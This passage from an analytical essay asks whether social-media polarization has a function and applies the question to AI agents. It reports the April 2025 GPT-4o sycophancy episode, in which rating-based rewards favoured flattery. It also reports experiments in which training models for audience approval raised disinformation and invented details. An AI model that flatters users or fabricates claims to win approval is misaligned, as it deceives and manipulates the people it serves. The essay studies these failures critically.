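Elster's feedback condition requires that something maintain polarization, the way a cup of tea stays hot only if something keeps heating it. If polarization instead persists because nothing reverses it, the way the cup stays on a desk because nothing moves it, engagement may explain how polarization began but not why it continues.

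Gauthier and colleagues attribute the persistence to the accounts people follow. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who were not switched. The new follows also changed their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher than in the feeds of people who were not switched. People seldom unfollow accounts, so a few weeks with the algorithm can shape a feed long after someone turns it off.

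This is a mixture of inertia and maintenance. The list of followed accounts stays the same because nobody changes it, while the opinions may need the steady supply of posts that the list provides. But a chronological feed shows those posts whether or not anyone clicks on them, so engagement no longer determines what this reader sees. Her attention may encourage the activists to keep posting, but so does the attention of their other readers. Her opinions therefore persist even though her engagement now does almost nothing to sustain them.

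Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether support this account. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. If so, being on Facebook at all, with its friends, groups and followed pages, sustained some of the polarization.

On Godfrey-Smith's view, a function depends on what has recently kept something in place. A tendency that ranking once strengthened could lose its function if it now persisted only because people never unfollow accounts, just as an organ can lose its function and remain in the body.

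The results from X call for caution because different people switched the algorithm on and off. Those who switched it off had been using it for an unknown time before the study, so nobody can say how much it had already changed their opinions. People who choose a chronological feed may also be easier or harder to influence than others. A cleaner experiment would switch the algorithm on for one group, switch it off again after seven weeks, and follow their opinions for a year. It would also need a treatment that changes hostility, because the effects that persisted on X were on opinions about policy and current events. Affective polarization did not change, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a change in it would have lasted.

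### Calmer feeds in an uncalm public

The browser extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Someone could spend ten minutes with the modified version of X at work and an hour with the ordinary one at home. The measured effects on hostility are therefore probably smaller than the true effects. Many participants also dropped out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the sign-up survey received 16,823 responses and the last survey received 3,739, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

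These experiments share a harder problem with product tests, which is that every participant stayed in the same public as everyone else. If a platform gave everyone the calmer feed, people would have less reason to write hostile posts, and users, once less polarized, would share fewer of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. The null results on Facebook and X have the same weakness, since a chronological feed still contains posts that people have learned to write for the algorithm.

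However, if giving everyone the calmer feed could increase its effect on hostility, it could also change its effect on engagement. People might spend more time on a platform where they expected decent treatment. Or they might miss the quarrels, which during the experiment continued elsewhere on the platform and supplied things to talk about. The small changes in time spent that Stray and colleagues measured are therefore an unreliable guide to how engagement would change if everyone had a calmer feed.

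Researchers may be able to find out on smaller networks. Members of the Challenge team are building an open recommender system that Bluesky users can adopt. If whole communities adopted it at different, randomly chosen times, researchers could compare hostility and platform use between communities. Members would still read posts from outside, but far more of the people they argued with would be using the same recommender.

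## Other senses in which the patterns might have functions

Nothing in the engagement loop seems to select polarized publics for the engagement they bring in. But people who say polarization has a function for platforms don't always mean that something selected it. Philosophers also use "function" in other senses, and polarization may have a function in some of them.

### What polarization contributes to holding attention

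The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in the 1970s that functions don't explain why a part exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes his alternative. We explain something a system can do, such as circulate blood, by what its parts do and how they fit together. We first divide this capacity into simpler ones, and then find the physical parts that have them. A part's contribution to the system's capacity is its role function.

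A part's history and usefulness don't matter here. If a new predator made flying so dangerous that it no longer helped a bird species survive, the birds' wings would still have a role in flight.

Suppose we want to explain a platform's capacity to hold attention. Someone opens the app, sees a post from the other side and writes an angry reply. The app notifies the author, who comes back to answer, and friends of both join in. The ranking model then predicts more replies to posts of this kind and ranks them higher. This exchange needs two hostile sides, since a user who despises the other party has nobody to quarrel with if everyone on the platform shares her views. So the contribution comes partly from a feature of the whole public. That feature can still have a role function, because role functions don't require selection.

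This covers only the first of Cummins's stages. The second requires evidence that real users behave this way often enough to matter, and in the experiments with less hostile feeds, people spent almost as much time on the platforms as before. This does not rule out a role function, because other posts may have kept people there instead, just as the remaining kidney compensates after a donation. Cummins doesn't require a part to be irreplaceable. Ernest Nagel's earlier theory did, since it explained the presence of hearts by claiming that blood could not circulate without them, and critics objected that an artificial heart can also pump blood.

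A role function also depends on which capacity we choose to study. Hostility may help a platform hold attention, but it may also make advertising harder to sell and prevent voters from learning what the candidates propose. Critics of Cummins complained that his theory can't distinguish the heart's real function from side effects such as its thumping noise. He replied that there is no objective distinction. The heart is a pump if we are explaining circulation and a noise-maker if we are explaining the sounds of the body. So a company and its critics could assign polarization different role functions and both be right.

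Another objection is that it seems odd to say that a piece of dirt has a function when it lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Cummins answered that functional explanations are worth giving only when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind. By this standard, it is not very informative to say that a platform holds attention because polarized people pay attention to it. The account of replies and notifications is more informative because it breaks the platform's capacity into steps that don't hold anyone's attention on their own.

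Even a good explanation of this kind leaves open why the public is polarized. It also gives us no reason to say that a public that calmed down had malfunctioned, since polarization would only have lost its role. But looking for roles can still be a useful start. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa argue that every proper function begins as a role function that then undergoes selection. A critic who found that hostility holds attention would know to look for that effect in the records of product tests.

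### Helping to maintain what maintains you

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to explain why a part is there without appealing to its evolutionary past. They object that on the selected effects theory, we learn from a heart's function about its ancestors but nothing about what it does for the body now.

Some philosophers explain functions by drawing on the study of systems that keep themselves going, such as a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes wax and draws in oxygen, and the burning keeps the flame going. They call this circular dependence closure. Closure is not enough for functions, though, because all the reactions in a candle combine to produce a single flame. A living cell also has what they call differentiation, which means that it makes distinct parts that help to maintain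 it in different ways. For example, its membrane keeps chemicals concentrated inside, while its DNA provides the template for replacing worn-out proteins.

A part has a function, in their view, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is differentiated.

A heart meets all three because it keeps the body alive, the body builds and feeds it, and other organs help in other ways. Bedau's pinned stick doesn't meet all three, because the backwash holds the stick in place but did not produce it, and the stick and backwash do not make a set of different parts that sustain them. The leaking hose fails for similar reasons.

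Garson (2017) offers panic disorder as a harder case in *Against Organizational Functions*. Someone feels lightheaded in a yoga pose, mistakes the feeling for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards she watches her body for signs of danger, which makes another attack more likely. She also avoids the pose, so she never finds out it is harmless. Her vigilance, her false belief and the attacks sustain one another in different ways, and so seem to meet the three conditions. But doctors do not think panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

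One could reply that functions belong only to parts that help the whole organism survive, but Garson answers that this would defeat the purpose of a theory that its defenders also want to apply to ecosystems. A better reply might be that a closed system has to produce its own parts, whereas the panic loop relies on nerves that the rest of the body built. This reply may save the theory but makes it harder to apply to platforms, which do not produce their users.

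Some parts of a platform are good candidates. The ranking system attracts users, their attention brings in advertising money, and the money pays the engineers who maintain the ranking system. Sales staff and moderators support the company in other ways. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa doubt that self-maintenance is much use in sociology, because the things sociologists study are not bounded organisms and do not cease to exist when someone tampers with their parts. A company fits the theory better than a society, since it has a payroll and can go bankrupt. But the members of a polarized public would go on living if the platform closed, and many also use rival platforms on the same day.

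Mossio and colleagues also distinguish functional things from useful ones. Oxygen helps maintain an animal, but the animal does not produce it, so oxygen is useful without having a function in the animal. Hostility from political parties and broadcasters could be useful to a platform in the same way.

If the platform helps to sustain the hostility, as the study of people who left Facebook suggests, polarization may partly meet the second condition. That could be enough, because the theory counts a fairly wide range of effects as functions. On this theory, a nose may even have a secondary function of holding up glasses, which most defenders of selected effects would deny. Polarization would still have to meet the first condition by helping to keep the platform going, and the evidence that it does so is weak.

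Polarization would not have to be indispensable to have a function of this kind. Mossio and colleagues point out that people can live without sight, but someone who goes blind has to find new ways of getting food and moving around. Similarly, if a platform's public becomes calmer and the company then has to change its notifications or buy sports rights to keep its users, polarization had probably been helping to maintain the company. If the company carries on as before and loses no users, polarization probably had no such function.

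Garson's example also suggests that hostility could be a self-maintaining system. People who expect insults look out for them and avoid their opponents, so they never learn that most opponents are milder than they seem. They also lash out, which gives the other side reason to do the same. If this loop counts as a self-maintaining system, insults have the function of keeping people hostile, whether or not any platform profits. That is close to saying that the insults in a feud are *for* prolonging it, which is not what critics of platforms mean. The theory could avoid this conclusion by requiring a system to produce its own parts, but then a platform and its public would not qualify either.

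### Would polarization come back?

A pattern can also depend on its effects in a way that shows only when something disturbs the pattern. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit 2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit begins with the familiar complaint that functional explanations in social science lack a mechanism. He accepts that selection sometimes supplies one, as when firms with profitable ways of making decisions outlast their competitors. In most cases, though, there seems to be no mechanism in the "black box" between the effect and the pattern.

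His solution is to explain why something is resilient, meaning that it would stay roughly the same if disturbed, rather than why it began or has lasted. Imagine a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching any. The posts don't explain why the ball started rolling or why it has kept to its path. But if a gust of wind blew it sideways, a post would knock it back, so the posts explain why its path is resilient.

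Pettit argues that economists need explanations of this kind too. They often explain behaviour by self-interest, yet people mostly explain themselves in terms of loyalty, fairness and friendship. Suppose a woman drives her neighbour to work every day because she likes him. She isn't acting from self-interest, but she might stop if the trips began to cost her a lot of money. Her self-interest then helps explain why the habit is reliable only while it stays cheap. Pettit sees no reason why functionalists can't appeal to standby causes if economists can.

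Applied to platforms, this gives critics a claim that the evidence so far hardly bears on. Elections and broadcasters may have made people hostile, and the hostility may now persist through inertia, in which case engagement explains neither how it began nor why it has lasted. But if people became less hostile and opened the app less often, staff would see the drop and try out changes until visits recovered. The changes that worked might be ones that made people hostile again, whether or not the staff knew it. The feedback that Elster demands would then not be operating at present, but it would start if hostility fell.

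A resilient pattern tends to return after it is disturbed. The opinions that outlasted X's algorithm showed inertia instead, like a cup that stays on a desk because nobody moves it and would also stay on the floor if somebody put it there.

Facebook weakened its demotion of posts "bad for the world" after visits fell, which suggests how staff might restore hostility among users if it declined. But the company restored objectionable material, and nobody reported whether users' hostility had fallen or recovered. Staff also don't always respond this way. Facebook later removed some engagement incentives from political content. Users could also restore the hostility themselves, by following angrier accounts or going back to arguments they missed.

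A direct test would be to suppress hostility and see whether it returned *because* engagement had fallen. Suppose a company demoted hostile posts in forty towns until surveys showed that people there had become less hostile. In twenty of them, it also added enough popular entertainment to keep visits at their old level. Separate teams who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would then run the feeds in the two sets of towns, free to change anything except the added entertainment.

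If hostility returned only in the towns where visits had fallen, that would be good evidence that engagement makes polarization resilient. If it returned equally in both sets of towns, something else, perhaps an election campaign, would be restoring it. If it returned in neither, polarization would not be resilient, at least over the period of the test. The company would also need to record who made the changes, because users and staff might restore hostility for different reasons.

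Without a test of this kind, it is too easy to claim that a company would bring polarization back if it disappeared, just as it is too easy to claim that there are posts beside a rolling ball. Even a successful test would not explain how the public became polarized or what has kept it polarized until now. But such a result would matter a great deal to a regulator, because a company that restored hostility whenever visits fell would undo the benefits of a temporary rule.

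Staff might also win back the lost visits with cookery videos. Engagement would then be resilient, but polarization would not.

### Does the whole system have a goal?

The last possibility is that the platform and its users together form a system with goals of its own. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, call such systems social machines, because people do some of the work of a machine's parts. One of their examples is the ESP game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score points by guessing the word the other will use for it. They can't communicate, so their best strategy is to choose the most obvious description. The players want points, but the game as a whole produces accurate labels for pictures. In a month, 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images.

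Cristianini and colleagues count something as an agent if it can choose among actions that affect its surroundings. It is autonomous if its own internal processes determine the choice, and goal-driven if its choices are, on average, better than random at achieving some outcome, which is its goal. YouTube's recommender system, together with its users, qualifies because it is better than random at getting people to watch. Each viewer may only want a good video, and none of them needs to know what the whole system is doing.

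This criterion is easy to meet. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, gives a thermostat as an example of an autonomous agent. We can usefully describe a thermostat by the temperature it maintains, so the ease of meeting the criterion is not itself a problem, but the criterion gives a system too many goals. Suppose people spend 20 minutes a day on a feed of random posts and 40 on a ranked one. Suppose the ranked feed also raises their hostility from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale and makes them go to bed later. The ranked feed is better than random at producing all three effects, so engagement, hostility and lack of sleep would all be its goals.

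Cristianini and colleagues connect their view with a slogan of the management theorist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". The slogan is a good reply to a company that answers complaints about its product by citing its mission statement, since stating a purpose doesn't give the product that purpose. But every system does many things, and the slogan doesn't distinguish the purpose from the side effects. Cristianini and colleagues sensibly treat echo chambers as emergent phenomena that are hard to predict, not as the system's goal, but their criterion gives them no clear reason to do so.

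A stricter criterion is based on how a system responds to obstacles. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe two signs of goal-directed behaviour, neither of which requires the system to have any idea of its goal. Persistence is the ability to correct errors and return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same goal by other means and from different starting points.

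A driver on her way home shows both. If she takes a wrong turn, she turns round, and if a bridge is closed, she takes another road. She also burns petrol on every trip, but only as a side effect. If she had an electric car, she would still drive home and would not look for another way to burn petrol.

Engagement on a platform looks more like getting home. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down X's feed, the posts that X had ranked next took their place, and engagement did not change significantly. That is some evidence of plasticity, though a small loss could have gone undetected. Facebook's staff showed persistence when they kept revising the "bad for the world" demotion until visits stopped falling.

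Polarization looks more like burning petrol. X's ranking rule predicts likes, replies and viewing time but not how users feel about the other party, so it would not treat a fall in hostility as something to correct. According to Bier, ragebait fell sharply after X changed the weight of replies, and he did not describe any other part of the system bringing it back. Researchers could test this in the towns in the proposed experiment where added entertainment keeps visits steady. If polarization is a goal of the system, hostility should return there too. If only engagement is a goal, the system should not act to restore it.

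The result may depend on whom we include in the system. Cristianini and colleagues say that users control the system no more than cogs control a machine, and they ask whether a company can be responsible for false news on a system it cannot steer. The change to X's reply weight suggests that companies can steer their systems at least roughly. If we include the staff, the system becomes much better at recovering lost engagement, because people can rewrite a ranking rule that no longer works. But it also has other goals, such as avoiding fines, and staff may accept less engagement to achieve them.

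Even the stricter criterion may be too broad, since a river reaches the sea from many starting points and flows round rocks on the way. Tugby, in *Teleology*, allows that the water cycle might be goal-directed, but others reject the whole approach because of such cases. Mossio and colleagues cite Bedau's objection that theories of this kind can't distinguish real goals from states that physical systems merely settle into. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a system has a goal, though failing it is still good evidence that an outcome isn't a goal.

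Polarization could have a function without being a goal. On the theory Tugby defends, something has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system, as the metal strip in a thermostat does by measuring the temperature. If engagement is a goal and polarization raises it, polarization could have a function in this sense. But Mossio and colleagues object that such theories can't distinguish functions from accidental contributions. For example, a World Cup final also raises engagement on X, but nobody thinks football has the function of doing so.

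The driver's goal explains why she is on a particular road only if she would have taken another had this one not led home. Similarly, engagement explains polarization only if the system would have polarized people less had polarization not raised engagement. Researchers could test this in communities where hostility drives people away, such as a network for knitters. If the same ranking system reduced hostility there while increasing it among people who enjoy political arguments, it would be reasonable to say the system polarizes people as a means to engagement.

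## What the case shows about populations of AI agents

Companies adjust other systems besides feeds in response to what people do. Chat assistants learn from users' ratings, and AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions over several steps, can learn from sales, votes or likes. Many agents now also post messages for one another to read. When many of them flatter, exaggerate or gather in one place, observers may want to explain the pattern by what it achieves. Such an explanation raises the same four questions as it does for platforms: what varies, whether the variants compete, which effect decides the winner, and whether the pattern is itself a variant.

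### An assistant that flattered too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model praised people, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

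The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes two stages at which selection could have favoured flattery. The first was reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

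An invented example shows how a small shift in weights could do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The result changes even though users' tastes stay the same, and nobody at the company has to want flattery.

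The second stage was a product test. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night staff were changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the old version.

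In training, responses varied, and some earned more reward than others. If flattering answers got more thumbs-up because they flattered, flattery had the function of winning approval, much as outrage in posts can have the function of winning likes. OpenAI says more cautiously that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Flattery's role in the product test is less clear. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so users may have liked it for those reasons. In that case, flattery would have been a by-product of the decision to launch, even if it had a function in training. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, so the trouble may have come from combining them. A better test would have compared the full update with a version that lacked only the new rating signal, as in the invented comparison of ranking rules.

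Millions of people were flattered in the same way at once only because OpenAI had given them all copies of one model, not because a flattered public had outcompeted an unflattered one. This copying makes a kind of homogenization easy, since everyone is talking to the same model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) compares the mutual influence between language models and their users to the echo chambers of recommender systems. It adds that personalizing the models would only replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

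### Messages that win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) set out to make models that beat rivals for an audience's approval, which OpenAI had not set out to do. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

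For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

Training made the models somewhat more persuasive but also less truthful. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a checker, found disinformation in 1.66% of the posts before training and 4.79% afterwards. El and Zou report this as a rise of 188.6%, which is a relative increase; in absolute terms, it is about three more posts in every hundred. The rate of harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure,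 although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, and another invented a silicone case for a watch.

The messages varied and competed, and readers' preferences determined which ones survived. It doesn't follow that readers preferred messages *because* they were false. Someone who hasn't seen the original article has no reason to like a death toll of 80 better than one of 78. The mention of silicone may have helped, but perhaps only by making the pitch sound specific, in which case a true detail would have worked as well. Specific claims would then have the function of winning customers, and the falsehoods would be a by-product of the model's tendency to make up details.

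Two results are also evidence against a simple trade-off between honesty and success. Llama's posts became more popular while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. With the first method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model won only 50.08% of its contests against the untrained one.

One could test whether the falsehoods helped El and Zou's model win by removing every message with a false claim before the readers chose. If a model trained this way won as often as theirs, the falsehoods had not helped. One could also train a copy on messages picked at random from each pair, to check whether training a model on its own writing makes it less accurate even without an audience.

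Simulated readers may not share real people's tastes, so El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to human participants. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which is good evidence that the persuasiveness carried over to people, at least in sales pitches. El and Zou did not run the same check on the social media posts, where Qwen's disinformation had risen most.

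They warn of a race to the bottom, in which competition makes every company's agents less honest. This could well happen if lies win customers, but a dishonest market would not have a function of its own, just as a polarized public does not.

### A social network without people

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, looks like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while people can watch. An owner enters an agent by installing a skill, a file of instructions for a particular task. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every half hour and works through it.

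*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical regularities of human communities among about 185,000 active AI agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Such patterns can prompt explanations in terms of purpose. For example, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that agents with more karma, a running score based on votes, tended to have more followers, and concluded that the agents "have developed a filter against noise".

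This conclusion has two problems. First, the pattern itself is in doubt. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function* and found a correlation of just 0.001 between karma and followers. Second, a script could produce the same pattern. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints a checklist for agents on Moltbook that includes following any agent whose content they have upvoted several times. Agents that obeyed it would follow those they had upvoted without having developed anything.

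If the agents had developed a filter together, feedback from the site should have changed their behaviour. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether votes had this effect. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and selected the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each. Software represented each post as a point, with posts of similar meaning close together. An agent that learned from votes should next write posts closer to its successes and further from its failures. On average, the agents moved towards neither. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random within each group, which removed any real connection with votes.

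A second test found that after an agent commented on a post, its next twenty posts were on average no more similar to that post than its previous twenty had been. Agents did not drift towards the site's average content either. Replies also seem to have had little effect, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads.

The finding about votes is limited evidence about the agents' ability to learn, because they had little to learn from. About 54% of posts got no upvotes, and in a group of ten where six posts scored zero, the choice of the three "worst" is arbitrary. The agents may have ignored votes or hardly received any, but in either case votes were not selecting what they wrote.

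Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet* by comparing what agents did before and after their most upvoted post. Agents with high karma posted more afterwards. Of 9,214 agents with a usable persona description, 71% then wrote posts that resembled it less. The researchers take this as evidence that social rewards change agents.

But an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards whatever won votes. Agents also drifted from their personas over time, with average similarity falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. And on 9 February, 96% of posts on the site followed a single template for trading in tokens called "mbc-20". If an agent's most popular post came before that day and the agent then joined in, it would look as if success had changed it. Feng and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis with a random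 post from each agent in place of its most popular one. If agents drifted just as much after a random post, votes would not explain the drift.

Agents respond to what they read. Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under others. But a model can produce a hostile reply because it has just read a hostile post and then be mild in its next thread, so conflict can spread through a thread without the agents themselves changing.

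The agents' instructions explain more of their behavior than the votes do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. Around 1 March, a new checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The checklist also made upvoting an explicit step. The share of comments with upvotes then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the researchers had just four days of data.

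These comparisons have no control group, and waves of new agents and spam arrived at the same time. Some are also weak evidence of obedience. A limit on new agents in February cut their first-day activity by 88%, but a server can enforce a limit whatever the agents have read. Still, the files explain at least one pattern. A single forum, "general", held 63% of all posts. Every example of how to post in the archived files used that forum, so the concentration doesn't show that agents like to gather in one place. Spammers then filled the forum with posts about cryptocurrency.

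Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network without the function, meaning that its votes and threads don't do what they do on human sites. On the selected effects theory, the voting system could still have a function. If Reddit kept voting because it brought good posts to the top, and Moltbook copied Reddit, then Moltbook's votes are supposed to sort posts but fail to.

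Agents like these would also give an engagement loop few individual preferences to learn from. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested nine ways of predicting which new forums an agent would use next. Suggesting the most popular forums worked about as well as the best method, and better than methods that modelled each agent's tastes, even for agents with more than a hundred recorded actions. The test covers only forums an agent had not used before, and most agents on Moltbook stick to one forum. Agents with richer memories might also develop steadier tastes. But a feed that learned from this population could easily show everyone the same popular material.

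### Polarization among simulated users

Researchers have also built networks in which language models play human users. In Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini played 500 users with characters based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Averaged over five runs, the network was highly segregated. About 92% of follows were between users on the same political side, assuming the paper's index has its usual definition. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and users with extreme views had slightly more influence than others.

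Larooij and Törnberg stress that these patterns appeared without complex recommendation algorithms. However, half of each user's feed came from strangers, and the system favoured strangers' posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement. When strangers' posts were shown in chronological order instead, the most popular user had an average of 56 followers, down from 203, but the political segregation remained and the link between extreme views and influence became stronger. In this model, then, ranking by engagement helps to explain why a few users get most of the attention, but it isn't needed to explain why users follow their own side.

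*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) left out engagement. Its 100 simulated users discussed remote work, and polarization was measured as the variance of their opinions, which ranged from −1 to 1. The recommendation system either connected unlinked users or showed individual posts to extra readers. It chose these users by shared connections or by a mix of shared connections and similar opinions.

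After 200 steps, polarization averaged 0.64 without recommendations, and recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. Part of the increase came from reading more messages. When each run stopped at the same number of messages, polarization with recommendations was between 0.68 and 0.72. The simulation had no clicks or likes, so the polarization can't have persisted because of any engagement it produced.

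Some of the polarization came from the language models. When a simulated user read a message from the other side, the model moved that user further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. The users had no memory of earlier messages, so they had not learned this from one another. One model played all hundred users, and its quirks appeared in each of them. People who share a quirk have usually influenced each other or had similar experiences, but agents may share one because they run on the same model.

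The designer of a simulation can also produce an echo chamber through the network. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) rebuilds an earlier echo-chamber simulation and separates features of the agents, such as memory, from features of their surroundings, such as the rule for whose posts they see. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) goes further in its own test by keeping every agent's opinion fixed. Any change in how much like-minded agents interact must then come from the network and from what the agents see.

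### Selection by exact copying

So far, agents look like a weaker case for functions than people do, since many of them don't seem to learn from feedback. But their case could be much stronger because an operator can copy an agent's prompt, skills, memory and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exactly, making as many copies as it can afford to run. Nobody can copy a person this way, let alone a polarized public. The differential copying that Millikan's theory requires can therefore be literal among agents.

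Copying alone is not selection. On Moltbook, agents fetched the same checklist, and a new version replaced the old one for all of them. Unless the operators compared versions and kept the one with better results, the checklist's wording has no selected effect. The mbc-20 template is also a doubtful case. Agents posted it more than 350,000 times in one day, but their owners may have told them to. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li, which found that humans had started many of the site's viral events.

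Suppose a company runs a thousand sales agents, half with skill file A and half with skill file B. File B contains an extra line telling agents to say that stock is running low. The agents with B sell 10% more, so the company copies B to all of them. If the line caused the extra sales, it clearly has the function of raising sales, even if no one at the company had noticed it.

File B might also contain better product descriptions, in which case the line about stock could have been copied only because it was in the same file. Exact copying makes this problem worse than it is in animals, because a copied file keeps everything, including its spelling mistakes. But the company can test the line's effect by deleting it and running the agents again, which is much easier than removing a trait from an animal, such as a zebra's stripes.

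After the company copies B, all thousand agents tell customers the same thing. Selection produced this homogenization, but the homogenization has no function. The company copied the file because it sold more, not because the agents were alike.

A pattern across a population can have its own function only if populations compete, or if an operator keeps some whole populations and discards others. Suppose a company has twenty teams of fifty agents that look for faults in software. In some teams, the agents have split into two camps that attack each other's findings. The split teams find an average of 12 faults a day and the others find 9. Every month, the company deletes the ten worst teams and replaces them with exact copies of the ten best, including their memories.

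If split teams win because they are split, the split has the function of finding faults. The split is itself a variant that beats its rivals by finding faults, and the company copies it along with the agents. Its function would belong to the polarized population rather than derive from a ranking rule or a training policy. Critics of platforms claim that polarization has this kind of function in human publics, but they cannot show it.

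The result depends on what the company copies. If it picked the best five hundred agents regardless of team and assigned them to new teams, it would break up the camps every month. It would then select individual habits, such as checking a colleague's work, and any split that formed again would be a consequence of those habits. The population-based training that can reward hidden incentives in recommender systems also copies individual learners rather than whole teams.

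Exact copies also avoid the problem that spoils product tests on platforms, where both groups belong to the same public and can influence each other. A company could save the whole state of a team of agents, start two copies from it, and remove the split from only one. The copies would have the same history and would not have to interact. The company would need many pairs because language models' outputs vary from run to run, and the method would fail if both copies dealt with the same customers. But for agents that work apart from people, an investigator could directly test what a pattern across a whole population contributes.

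### What an investigator would need to know

If thousands of agents flatter, lie or quarrel, their behaviour alone doesn't show whether the pattern has a function. Four kinds of record would help to determine this.

1. **The versions.** The investigator needs every version of the weights, prompts, skills and memories, with dates, including the ones that lost. Public archives can supply part of this for Moltbook, but they caught the March checklist only on 5 March, some days after the researchers think it took effect. Agents' own configuration files sit on their owners' machines, where outsiders can't see them.
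2. **What the operator kept.** This includes how many copies of each version were running and whether the operator replaced single agents or whole groups. OpenAI admits that its release notes for the flattering update said too little about what had changed.
3. **The measure that decided.** OpenAI names ratings, paired comparisons and usage, but not how much each counted. An investigator would also want to know when staff overruled the figures, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update. The company has since committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even if product tests look good.
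4. **What happened when somebody suppressed the pattern.** The record should cover the measure as well as the pattern, since a fall in flattery matters to the question of function only if we know what happened to approval.

For agents that might learn, there should also be a log of what each one saw. Li, Han and Zhang point out that Moltbook's public data include what agents posted but not what they were shown. Without that log, nobody can distinguish an agent that ignored its votes from one that never saw them.

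Moltbook's attempt to restrict cryptocurrency promotion shows how much can be missing even when the history looks informative. On 14 February, Moltbook changed its instructions to forbid such promotion in the general forum. These posts fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. Other posts fell too, so cryptocurrency's share of the forum dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7% at first, though it later reached 15.1%. On 25 February, Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents and added a puzzle for agents to solve before their posts appeared. Over the next week, cryptocurrency made up 53.1% of the forum.

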